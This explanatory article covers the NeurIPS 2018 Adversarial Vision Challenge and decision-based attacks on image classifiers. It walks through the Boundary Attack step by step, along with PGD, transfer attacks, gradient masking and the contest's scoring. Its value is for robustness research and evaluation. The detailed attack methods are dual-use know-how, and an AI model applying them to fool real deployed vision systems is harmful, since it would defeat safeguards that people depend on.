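# The NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge and decision-based attacks

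## Adversarial examples and what an attacker can see

The Adversarial Vision Challenge was a 2018 competition between programs that name the object in a photograph (classifiers) and programs that alter the photograph slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong (attacks). It was part of the competition track of the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a large annual machine-learning conference. Researchers at the University of Tübingen organized it with colleagues from Google Brain, Pennsylvania State University and EPFL in Lausanne. For each photograph, an attack could send the classifier at most 1,000 images of its own, and it received only a label for each.

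An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a deep neural network misclassify it, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on different data. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, give the example of VGG-19, a widely used image network, which might label a photograph "tiger cat" but label it "bus" after a slight change to the pixels. In *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, their proposal for the contest, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018) counted 11 papers on adversarial examples in Google Scholar for 2014 and 612 for 2017.

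It helps to think of an image as a point. The contest used color images of 64 by 64 pixels, so each one is a list of 12,288 numbers (64 × 64 × 3 color channels) and a point in a space of 12,288 dimensions. A classifier divides this space into regions, each with its label, and the surface at which the label changes is the decision boundary. An adversarial example for the tiger cat lies just across that boundary from the original photograph. The contest measured how far apart two images x and x′ are by their L2 distance, the square root of the summed squared differences:

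d(x, x′) = √( Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² )

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record is 1/255. Shifting all 12,288 values by that step gives an L2 distance of about 0.43, while changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1. L2 distance therefore only roughly reflects what a person would notice, but it is exact and takes little computation.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered an explanation for why the boundary is so close. It needs only a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. If every input value shifts by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of input values. The total change grows with n, which is in the thousands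 even for a small picture, although each value moves by only ε. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same method to work, and changed the label that the network GoogLeNet gave to a photograph by shifting each value by 0.007, about one 8-bit step.

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, so an image of a tiger cat could be labelled "bus" or as another kind of cat. A targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that targeted attacks are strictly harder. They are also more informative on data with many similar classes, where an untargeted attack can succeed through a minor error such as labelling a German shepherd "Doberman". For a defender, untargeted attacks are harder to resist than targeted ones.

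### Four levels of access

How closely an adversarial image can match the original photograph depends a good deal on what the attacker can learn about the model. The cases below all use the tiger cat example.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the network, including its weights, and can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The loss is the number that training reduces, and it is high when the network gives the true label a low probability. The gradient shows, for each pixel value, whether raising it would raise the loss and how steeply. A single computation therefore shows the attacker how to change every pixel at once to make the true label, "tiger cat", less likely.

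Now suppose the attacker can only send in images, and the model returns "tiger cat, 91 percent". The attacker can change one pixel value slightly, send the image again and read 90.8 percent. Doing this for every value gives a numerical estimate of the gradient. For an image of the contest's size, the plain version takes 12,289 queries (a query is one input sent to the model and the answer that comes back) to estimate a single gradient. There are cleverer methods, such as NES, which according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) works with a limited number of queries but makes larger changes to the image.

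If the model returns only a label, without a percentage, the attacker sees "tiger cat" for the nudged image and "tiger cat" again for the next one. Almost every small change gives the same result, and the attacker learns something only where the label flips. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) describes attackers who see only labels as weaker but more realistic, because labels carry less information than probabilities and are more often available. A decision-based attack uses only the final label. The best-known one in 2018 was the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image already on the wrong side of the decision boundary and moves gradually back toward the original photograph.

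An attacker who cannot query the model at all can train or download another classifier, called a surrogate model, use its gradients to compute an adversarial example, and hope that the example also fools the target. This is a transfer attack. It often works, but not dependably. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) puts the share of examples that transfer at anywhere from a few percent to almost 100 percent, depending on the two models and the data. Attackers can also combine transfer with queries, as Papernot and colleagues did when they used label queries to build the surrogate. They sent synthetic images to the target, trained a local network on the returned labels, moved the images in the directions that most changed the local network's output, and asked for labels again, so that the local network gradually learned the target's decision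 boundary.

A white-box attacker can do everything a label-only attacker can, because anyone who holds the weights can run the model themselves and read off its labels. Robustness against white-box attackers therefore implies robustness against label-only attackers, but, as Carlini and colleagues stress, the converse is false. A model that withstands 1,000 label queries might fail immediately against an attacker who has its gradients.

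### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The standard white-box attack of the period is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The older fast gradient sign method, from the 2014 work of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one large step: it moves each pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. PGD takes many small steps instead, usually from a random starting point near the photograph. After each step it checks whether the image has left the permitted neighborhood and, if so, moves it back to the nearest permitted point. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write a step as

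xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where L is the loss, θ the network's weights, y the true label, α the step size and Π the move back into the neighborhood. Their neighborhood allowed each pixel value to change by at most ε, a limit on the largest single change (the L∞ distance) and so a different yardstick from the contest's L2. For several test images they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. That was a reasonable bet, but it was a conjecture.

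Adversarial training turns the attack into a defense. At each training step the program attacks the current network, then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the resulting images correctly. Mądry and colleagues state the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part searches for the permitted change δ that does the most damage to a training image x, and the outer part searches for weights that keep that damage small on average. The usual measure of success is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack of limited size. Against their strongest attacks, Mądry and colleagues reported 89 percent on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 46 percent on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The same CIFAR-10 model scored 64 percent against transfer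 attacks and other attacks without direct access to it, because those attacks are weaker.

### Gradient masking

Some defenses make the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. For example, if a classifier first rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels, a tiny change to the input usually has no effect and occasionally causes a jump. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no gradient to follow, even though the decision boundary may have hardly moved. This is called gradient masking. Kurakin and colleagues note that adversarial training often produces it by accident, because a network can lower its training loss by degrading the attack's gradients instead of pushing the boundary away.

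Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses accepted for 2018 by ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference. The defenses' inventors claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof, and seven of the nine defenses relied on masked gradients. The three researchers got past six of those seven completely and one partly, within the limits on image changes that each defense's inventors had set. To handle rounding and similar steps, they ran the image through the whole classifier as usual, but computed the gradient as if the step left its input unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough over many iterations. Four of the seven defenses, taken on their own, ended at zero percent accuracy. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, also among the nine, kept 47 percent on CIFAR-10, close to what its makers had claimed.

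Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of gradient masking. One is that a white-box attack does worse than an attack that doesn't use gradients. Extra information cannot hurt a competent attacker, so when this happens the gradients are probably at fault. The signs are useful but not conclusive. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) later warned in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although some cases of masking do not show the listed signs.

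This is why researchers are interested in attacks that don't use gradients. Confidence scores help little, because a defense that flattens the model's output around each image ruins the numerical estimate of the gradient as well as the gradient itself. Decision-based attacks, which use only the model's label, are harder to block this way. If such an attack tries a nearby image that the model mislabels, it detects the error whatever the gradients look like. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues, whose group included four of the contest's organizers, recommend including at least one label-only attack in any evaluation, though they warn that such attacks are slow. They also note that models that add randomness to their answers were an exception and defeated most gradient-free attacks of the time. The contest ruled out this defense by requiring models to give the same answer to the same image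 every time.

### What a successful attack proves

A photograph's minimum adversarial distance, for a given model, is the smallest L2 distance at which any adversarial example exists. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate it with attacks, which give only an upper bound.

If an attack on the tiger cat photograph finds an image at distance 0.8 that the model labels "bus", the minimum distance is at most 0.8, and anyone can confirm this by submitting the image to the model. If another attack on the same photograph finds nothing below 2.0, the minimum may still be 0.8, or 0.1. The model may be robust, or the attack may have been hampered by masked gradients, too few steps or a badly chosen step size. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) describes a failure unrelated to robustness, in which the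 loss on an image is so close to zero that the computed gradient is inaccurate and misdirects the attack. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, 2021) proposes six automatic checks for such failures and tests them on more than 15 models.

Testing a system on many random inputs without finding a failure gives only limited evidence that it is robust. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random trials have just under a 0.1 percent chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who searches deliberately may still find one.

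A lower bound, a distance below which no adversarial example exists, requires a mathematical proof, which is hard to obtain for large networks. In practice people run many different attacks and keep the smallest distance that any of them finds. A new attack can only lower that number or leave it unchanged. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) tried an attack that does not use gradient descent. They measured robust accuracy similar to, and sometimes well below, what PGD and other established attacks had given. Where it was lower, the earlier figures had overestimated robustness. Rankings of models are fragile for the same reason. If the best attacks so far reach one model at distance 1.0 and another at 1.5, the second may be more robust, or a better attack may find a closer adversarial example for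 it.

### The two forerunners

If a defense is only as good as the attacks it has been tested against, its inventor is a poor choice to test it. Two earlier projects had tried to recruit outside attackers, and the organizers of the 2018 challenge name both as examples to follow.

Google Brain ran a contest for NIPS 2017 that had 107 defenses in its final round. Attacks could not query the defenses, so they had to produce images likely to fool any classifier. The winning defense correctly labeled 95 percent of the adversarial images on average across all attacks, but only 12 percent under the attack that worked best against it.

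The other was the Robust Vision Benchmark, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge started in August 2017 and kept open for continuous submissions. It let attacks query each model's confidence scores and gradients. The organizers considered this interesting for measuring robustness but unrealistic as a security scenario, because a deployed system seldom gives users that much information.

*Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020), the report on the results, places the new contest between the two. Attackers could query a particular model and tailor images to it, and such images are much harder to defend against than the all-purpose images of 2017. They could not see scores or gradients, which the organizers thought "easily masked and thus rarely useful".

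## The Boundary Attack and its first laboratory tests

Almost all attacks before December 2017 started with the original photograph and changed it until the label flipped. The Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues published that month, instead starts with an image that already has a wrong label and need not resemble the photograph. It moves this image closer to the photograph in many small random steps, checking that the label stays wrong.

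An untargeted attack on the tiger cat photograph starts from noise, with every pixel value drawn at random between 0 and 255. If the model labels the noise "tiger cat", the program draws again. A targeted attack starts from any image that the model already gives the target label, such as a photograph of a bus. An image counts as adversarial here if its label meets the attacker's condition, so a bus that the model correctly labels "bus" is a valid start. The attacker can use other conditions, such as requiring that "tiger cat" not appear among the model's top five labels, as long as the attacker can find one input that meets the condition.

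### How one step works

Let o be the original photograph, x the current adversarial image and d(o, x) the L2 distance between them. At each step the attack proposes a random change η to x. Ideally η would be as random as possible (in technical terms, drawn from a maximum-entropy distribution) within three constraints. The result must be a valid image:

0 ≤ xᵢ + ηᵢ ≤ 255 for every pixel value i

The length of the change must be a fixed fraction δ of the current distance, so that steps shrink as the image gets closer:

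‖η‖ = δ · d(o, x)

And the change must reduce the distance by a fraction ε:

d(o, x) − d(o, x + η) = ε · d(o, x)

Sampling from exactly this distribution is difficult, so Brendel, Rauber and Bethge approximate it:

1. Draw each ηᵢ independently from a normal distribution, then rescale and clip the result so that it has the right length and gives a valid image.
2. Project the changed image onto the sphere around o that passes through x. The image has now moved sideways, and its distance from the photograph is the same as before. This is the orthogonal step.
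3. Move the image a small distance straight toward o.
4. Query the model. If the image is still adversarial, it replaces x. If not, discard it and draw a new η from the old x.

A failed proposal uses queries but never makes the result worse, so the attacker can stop at any time and keep the closest adversarial example found so far.

A two-dimensional case shows why this works. Suppose an image has only two pixel values, which can be any real numbers, so it is a point in the plane. The original is at (0, 0), and the model labels a point "bus" if its first coordinate is at least 1 and "tiger cat" otherwise. The decision boundary is then a vertical line, and the closest adversarial example is (1, 0), at distance 1.

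The attack starts at (3, 4), a "bus" image at distance 5 from the original. With δ = 0.2, the orthogonal step has length 1 and runs along the circle of radius 5. If it goes clockwise, it ends at about (3.74, 3.32). With ε = 0.1, the move toward the original cuts the distance by 10 percent to 4.5, which puts the image at about (3.36, 2.99). The model labels it "bus", so the attack keeps it. A counterclockwise step would also have succeeded, because the boundary is still far away.

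Some steps later, the image might be at (1.2, 1.6), at distance 2. A counterclockwise step leads to (0.86, 1.81), which is classified as "tiger cat", so the attack discards it. A clockwise step leads to (1.49, 1.33) and, after the move inward, to (1.34, 1.20), which is still classified as "bus" and is at distance 1.8. The attack drifts along the boundary toward (1, 0) because steps in the other direction fail, and it never calculates where the boundary lies.

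In a two-dimensional drawing, a sideways step can go only two ways, and one of them leads to a closer adversarial example. An image of the contest's size has 12,287 independent sideways directions. If one particular direction leads to a closer adversarial example, a random sideways step typically moves only about 1/111 of its length along that direction, and is as likely to go backward as forward. This is the main reason the attack needs so many queries.

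### Step sizes and the stopping rule

The attack has only two parameters that matter, δ and ε, and it adjusts both as it runs. To set δ, it checks whether the image is still adversarial after the orthogonal step alone. Near the boundary, if the step is short enough that the boundary looks flat, about half of all orthogonal steps should stay on the adversarial side. The attack reduces δ when the share is much lower and increases δ when the share is close to half or higher. It sets ε in the same way, using the share of steps toward the original image that succeed.

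As the image nears the closest point it can reach, ε has to shrink. In the example, an image at (1.01, 0) cannot move inward by even 1 percent without becoming "tiger cat". The attack has converged when ε approaches zero, which in practice means falling below a set threshold. Foolbox, the Tübingen group's library of attacks, starts both step sizes at 0.01 and multiplies or divides them by 1.5. It stops when ε falls below 0.0000001 or after 25,000 steps. To reach that threshold, ε must decrease 29 more times than it increases.

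The attack can converge without finding the minimum adversarial distance, because a random walk that stays close to the boundary can miss a nearer region elsewhere. When Brendel and colleagues ran the attack ten times on the same image, the runs ended at two different adversarial images at similar distances, which suggests that the choice of starting point has little effect on the final distance.

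### Results on undefended networks

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge compared their attack with three white-box attacks: the fast gradient sign method, DeepFool and the Carlini & Wagner attack. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear around the current image, calculates the nearest class boundary, steps toward it and repeats. The Carlini & Wagner attack uses an optimizer to jointly minimize the size of the change and a term that stays high until the label is wrong.

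They ran the attacks on 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with small convolutional networks that Carlini and Wagner had used before. They also used 250 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with three widely used networks: VGG-19, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3. Their score is the squared L2 distance divided by the number of pixel values, and they report the median over all images. A lower score means a closer adversarial example and so a stronger attack. The results for untargeted attacks were:

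| Attack | MNIST (×10⁻³) | CIFAR-10 (×10⁻⁶) | VGG-19 (×10⁻⁷) | ResNet-50 (×10⁻⁷) | Inception-v3 (×10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 42 | 25 | 10 | 10 | 9.7 |
| DeepFool | 4.3 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Carlini & Wagner | 2.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| Boundary Attack | 3.6 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

The Boundary Attack found the smallest perturbations of the four attacks on CIFAR-10 and the second smallest on the other networks, although it used only the network's output labels. With pixel values from 0 to 1, its median L2 distance was about 0.13 on CIFAR-10 and 0.12 on ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 distance is spread over some 150,000 values, so the typical change per value is about a twelfth of the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. Rounding the image to save it as an ordinary file would alter it more than the attack did. Distances this small are useful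 for measuring where the decision boundary lies, but a person would be unable to see even much larger changes.

In targeted attacks, the white-box Carlini & Wagner attack kept an advantage. The Boundary Attack's adversarial examples were farther from the original images by about 5 percent on CIFAR-10, 16 percent on MNIST and 32 percent on VGG-19.

Cheng, Le and colleagues soon disputed the claim that a label-only attack can match the best white-box attacks. In *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018), they repeated the untargeted comparison on 100 images per dataset. In their runs, the Carlini & Wagner attack beat the Boundary Attack on every dataset, with an average distance of 0.10 against 0.15 on CIFAR-10. According to the paper, the results differed because the earlier experiment ran Carlini & Wagner with a single setting of the weight that balances its two aims, instead of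 searching for the best weight for each image.

Their explanation is doubtful. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge write that they left the original program at its default settings, and Foolbox's version of the Carlini & Wagner attack searches over the weight by default. But Carlini & Wagner does seem to have underperformed, since the much quicker DeepFool beat it on four of the five networks in the table. The safer conclusion is that the Boundary Attack gets close to good white-box attacks on undefended networks if it has enough queries.

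### The test on distilled networks

The stronger argument for label-only attacks was that masked gradients would not stop them. To test this, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge attacked networks trained with defensive distillation, a defense from 2016. It relies on a modified version of the formula that turns a network's raw outputs x, called logits, into probabilities:

softmax(x, T)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ / T)

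A higher temperature T makes the probabilities more even. The defender trains one network at a high T, then trains a second network of the same design on the first one's probabilities, also at that T. Users run the second network at T = 1.

Suppose T was 20 in training and the finished network produces logits of 40 for "tiger cat" and 20 for "bus". At T = 20, this gives "tiger cat" a probability of 73 percent. At T = 1, the same logits give 99.9999998 percent. The loss is then so close to zero that its gradient with respect to the image almost vanishes. Gradient attacks that had succeeded almost every time dropped to a success rate of 0.5 percent. Carlini and Wagner restored the rate to nearly 100 percent by taking the gradient of the logits instead.

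The Boundary Attack received only the label with the highest probability. On MNIST its median score was 4.2 × 10⁻³ for the distilled network and 3.6 × 10⁻³ for the ordinary one. On CIFAR-10 the scores were 13 × 10⁻⁶ and 5.6 × 10⁻⁶. The fast gradient sign method failed on both distilled networks. Brendel and colleagues call the sizes of the changes "fairly similar" with and without distillation. That is accurate for MNIST, where the changes were 8 percent larger with distillation, but generous for CIFAR-10, where they were about 50 percent larger. Even on CIFAR-10, the typical change was less than one 8-bit step per pixel value, so distillation had not made the network robust in any useful sense.

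This is a good check that the method works as intended, because researchers already knew the adversarial examples existed. It is weaker evidence about defenses in general.

### The price in queries

The published distances took far more queries than the contest would allow. On ResNet-50, averaged over 20 images, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge counted how often each attack ran the network forward to get an output and backward to get a gradient:

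| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 7 | 37 |
| Carlini & Wagner | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Boundary Attack | 1,200,000 | 0 |

For a label-only attacker each forward pass is a query, so the attack used 1,200 times the contest's allowance of 1,000.

According to the Boundary Attack paper, an attacker who wants only an imperceptible change needs far fewer queries. In one targeted example, the attack started from a picture of a Dalmatian and moved toward a photograph of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, a person would clearly see a cat and no trace of the dog, but the network still classified the image as a Dalmatian. Even 10,000 queries is ten times the contest's limit for a single image.

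The re-runs by Cheng and colleagues show how slowly the distance falls. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 network, the Boundary Attack reached an average distance of 5.98 after about 123,000 queries and 3.77 after about 261,000. Doubling the number of queries cut the distance by more than a third, so the attack was still far from convergence. On MNIST it had nearly converged by 60,000 queries, and another 83,000 reduced the distance by only 1 percent.

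In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) used a looser target that better suits a small query budget. They counted an attack on an ImageNet photograph as successful once the average squared change per pixel value fell below 0.001, which is an L2 distance of 12.27. The Boundary Attack needed a median of 4,020 queries in the runs that reached this target within 30,000. So even reaching a distance about a hundred times the one in the original ResNet-50 results usually took several thousand queries. Each step in their implementation used two queries, one after the orthogonal move and one after the move inward, so 1,000 queries allow 500 steps.

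The contest's images were smaller than ImageNet's, which helps the attacker because there are fewer directions to search. None of these experiments tested the attack with 1,000 queries on images of that size, but its slow progress elsewhere left a lot of room for improvement. Brendel and colleagues had suggested improving it by learning a better proposal distribution for a particular model, or by using recent successes and failures to choose the next step.

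### Other label-only attacks before the contest ended

Label-only attacks already existed in 2017, but they were limited. Some worked only on classifiers with simple decision regions, such as linear classifiers. An attacker could also search along a random line away from the photograph until the label changed, but the resulting distortion was large and obvious. The surrogate method of Papernot and colleagues worked well on handwritten digits, but nobody had yet shown that it scaled to CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

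Three further approaches appeared before the contest ended in November 2018. In April, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) introduced a substitute for the missing confidence score. The attack starts from an image with the target label, adds random noise to many copies and counts how many keep the label. More copies keep it when the image is deep inside the target region than when it is near the edge, so the count roughly tracks the score, and a score-based attack can use it instead. The targeted attack succeeded on 90 of 100 ImageNet photographs while changing each pixel value by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it took a median of 2.7 million queries, compared with 11,550 when the real scores were available.

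In July, Cheng, Le and colleagues turned the problem into a search over directions. For any direction θ from the original image, let g(θ) be the distance to the first point where the label changes. An attacker can measure g(θ) with label queries alone, by stepping outward until the label changes and then repeatedly halving the interval. Unlike the label, g usually changes smoothly with θ, so standard optimization methods can search for the direction that minimizes it. On MNIST, this gave a distance of 1.05 after about 52,000 queries, smaller than the Boundary Attack reached after 143,000. On targeted CIFAR-10 attacks, the new method ended slightly farther from the original image than the Boundary Attack did. It also worked on decision trees, which have no gradients.

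In September, Guo, Frank and Weinberger kept the Boundary Attack but replaced its pixel-by-pixel noise with low-frequency noise, which varies smoothly across the image. They draw random strengths for the lowest frequencies in the discrete cosine transform, the decomposition used in JPEG files, and set the rest to zero. Keeping the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction leaves 1/64 of the original dimensions to search. According to the 2019 revision of their paper, this reduced the median number of queries for the looser target from 4,020 to 1,128, close to the contest's limit. Smooth noise also helped transfer attacks. According to *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019), Zhou and colleagues had improved transfer in 2018 by suppressing the high frequencies of a perturbation. A related variant of the Boundary Attack, *Guessing Smart* (2018), came out in December,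 just after the contest.

### Undefended models and defended ones

Apart from the distilled networks and a trial on two commercial services, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge attacked only undefended networks. Their results show that labels are enough to find very close adversarial examples on such networks. The results don't show how well the attack would work against a model whose makers had moved the decision boundary away from the images, for example by adversarial training.

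Tests by Guo and colleagues also suggested that a simple defense could stop the attack. They filtered the input to a ResNet-50 network with either JPEG compression or a reduction of each color value to 3 bits. Both filters remove fine noise, which is what the Boundary Attack adds. The original attack made no progress against either filter, while the low-frequency version reduced the average squared change to about 0.001 after 30,000 queries. Both versions attacked the same network, so the original attack's failure was little evidence of how close the nearest adversarial example was.

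## How the competition was run and scored

The Adversarial Vision Challenge tested label-only attacks against models that other teams had built to resist them, and allowed each attack at most 1,000 queries per photograph. The contest ran from July 18 to November 1, 2018, on crowdAI, a website for machine-learning competitions now called AIcrowd. The organizers announced the results on November 9.

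Teams could enter classifiers in a robust model track and attack programs in two other tracks, one for untargeted and one for targeted attacks. In their proposal, Brendel and colleagues give the example of an untargeted attack that stops a classifier from recognizing a stop sign, and a targeted attack that makes it read a $10 check as a $1,000,000 check. Attackers tried to find the adversarial image closest to the original, measured by L2 distance, while the makers of models tried to keep that distance large. The 2017 contest had instead fixed the permitted size of the change and counted the classifiers' errors. The use of median L2 distance was a difference from earlier contests, according to TJUMM, the website of a group whose team came fourth in both attack tracks.

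The organizers, Brendel and colleagues, report 352 participants in the model track, 96 in the untargeted track and 63 in the targeted track, with well over 3,000 submissions in total. About 2,000 of these were models, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), a paper on the method behind the winning defense. Other participants give different figures. TJUMM reports more than 300 models and attacks from more than 400 teams, while *Guessing Smart* reports more than 60 teams. The larger team count may include everyone who signed up, and the smaller only teams with a working entry. The organizers' numbers are probably the best because they ran the evaluation, but adding up their three participant figures would count some people more than once, since a team could enter several tracks.

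The prizes were $250 in cloud computing credits for each of the 20 leading teams in each track on September 28, or $15,000 in all. Amazon provided another $65,000 worth of computing for the evaluation.

### Images and submissions

The contest used Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 100,000 color images of 64 by 64 pixels, 500 in each of 200 classes. The organizers chose it as a compromise between full ImageNet, which takes so much computation that it would have kept many teams out, and CIFAR-10, whose images are so small that even people often find them hard to recognize.

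The organizers collected new test photographs, released 500 for development and kept the rest secret until the contest ended. The results report gives a total of 600 secret test images, which is too low if the final used 500 fresh images and the two earlier rounds each used a different 200, for a total of 900.

Participants submitted code. The crowdAI system turned each submission into a Docker image, a package that contains a program and everything it needs to run. It then started one model and one attack in an isolated network, where they could communicate only with each other, through a very limited interface. For each image an attack sent, it received a class number from 0 to 199, according to a copy of the organizers' software guide in Ecosyste.ms' *NIPS Adversarial Vision Challenge*.

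Each answer from the model has 200 possible values and so carries at most log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits of information, which means 1,000 answers carry at most about 7,600 bits. A contest image has 12,288 pixel values, so an attack got less than one bit per pixel value from the model it was attacking. This made information from other sources, such as a surrogate model, very useful.

Models also had a time limit of 40 milliseconds to label each image on a K80, an Nvidia graphics processor for data centers. This kept defenders from combining many networks or running slow checks on each image. An attack had 900 seconds for a batch of ten photographs. If the model used its full 40 milliseconds every time, the 10,000 queries for the batch took 400 seconds. That left 50 seconds per photograph for the attack's own calculations, such as computing gradients on surrogate models.

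Teams could submit up to five entries per track every 24 hours, and the system scored each entry on 200 validation images against the current top five entries on the opposing side.

### The baselines

The organizers published three baseline models with their weights:

- an ordinary ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50
- a ResNet-50 trained with adversarial logit pairing, a form of adversarial training that also penalizes differences between the network's logits for a photograph and for its adversarial version (other researchers reported that white-box attacks defeat it in the same month that the contest opened)
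- a ResNet-18 with "frozen" noise, which is built into the network and stays the same, so that an image always gets the same label

These models gave defenders a starting point, but they also gave attackers three ready-made surrogate models for the contest's 200 classes.

Untargeted attacks had five baselines. Two added random noise to the photograph, one Gaussian and the other "salt and pepper", which turns scattered pixels black or white. The third was the Boundary Attack with fewer steps. The last two were transfer attacks that used the ResNet-50 baseline as their surrogate, one with a single gradient step and the other with many small ones.

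The targeted track had three baselines. One blended an image of the target class into the photograph until the label changed. Another was the Boundary Attack. The third, the pointwise attack, starts from an image that already has the target label and resets its pixel values to those of the photograph wherever this doesn't change the label. At one query per value, 1,000 queries can test only 8 percent of the values in a contest image. The proposal had also listed a targeted transfer attack, but the final baselines did not include one.

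### How models and attacks got their scores

A model's score depends on the five best untargeted attacks, a set called A₅. For a model m and a photograph s, let ŝₐ(s, m) be the adversarial image that attack a finds. The organizers took the smallest distance that any of the five attacks reached:

d_min(m, s) = min over a in A₅ of d(s, ŝₐ(s, m))

The score is the median of these distances over the set S of all test photographs:

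ModelScore(m) = median over s in S of d_min(m, s)

A higher score is better. Suppose that five attacks, A to E, reach the following distances against one model on five photographs (the numbers are invented):

| Photograph | A | B | C | D | E | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger cat | 2.1 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Bus | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Teapot | 3.6 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
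| Pizza | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Bridge | 5.2 | 28 (failed) | 6.0 | 4.4 | 7.1 | 4.4 |

In order, the smallest distances are 0.8, 1.4, 1.6, 2.5 and 4.4. The middle value is 1.6, and this is the model's score.

No single attack has a median distance as low as the model's score. Attack B has the lowest median, 2.0, followed by A with 2.1. The model's score is lower because it is the median of the smallest distances that any attack achieves on each photograph. Removing attack A would not change the score, despite its low median, because it never achieves the smallest distance. An attack with a higher median can affect the score more if it does better than the others on some photographs.

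The organizers chose the median because a few extreme values hardly affect it. If all five attacks had failed on the bridge and it had counted as 28, the mean of the smallest distances would have risen from 2.1 to 6.9, while the median would have stayed at 1.6. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* describes the leading models' results as mean distances. This may just be loose wording, but a mean and a median can differ a lot, as in this example.

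For an attack, the organizers put its distances on all photographs and on the five best models, M₅, into one pool and took the median:

AttackScore(a) = median over s in S and m in M₅ of d(s, ŝₐ(s, m))

A lower score is better. In the example, attack B's five distances would be combined with those from four other models, and its score would be the 13th smallest of the 25 distances. The final used 500 photographs, so the pool had 2,500 distances.

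Because the results are pooled, a good attack score doesn't prove that the attack works on all the leading defenses. An attack that finds very close adversarial images for three of the five models has 15 small numbers out of 25, so its score is small even if it fails on every photograph with the other two models.

When an attack failed, the organizers recorded the distance from the photograph to a uniform gray image, according to AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)* (2018). For a photograph whose pixel values typically differ from gray by a quarter of the full range, that distance is 0.25 × √12,288, or about 28, which is the value in the table.

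### Mistakes on clean images

If a model mislabels a photograph even without an attack, the minimum adversarial distance for that photograph counts as zero, according to AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)* (2018).

How much this lowers a model's score depends on which photographs it gets wrong. Suppose the model in the example mislabels the clean images of the tiger cat and the bus. The smallest distances are then 0, 0, 1.6, 2.5 and 4.4, and the score is still 1.6, because both photographs were already below the median. If the model mislabels the teapot and the bridge instead, the distances are 0, 0, 0.8, 1.4 and 1.6, and the score falls to 0.8. With three mistakes out of five, the score is zero, even if no attack succeeds on the other two photographs.

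A model that mislabels more than half the clean images therefore always scores zero, however robust it is on the rest. Errors on fewer images also lower the score. If a model mislabels 30 percent of the clean images, these fill the bottom 30 percent of the ranking. Its score is then the distance below which 29 percent of the correctly labeled images fall, instead of 50 percent for a model with no errors. With 45 percent errors, that share drops to 9 percent, so the score depends on the images that are easiest to attack.

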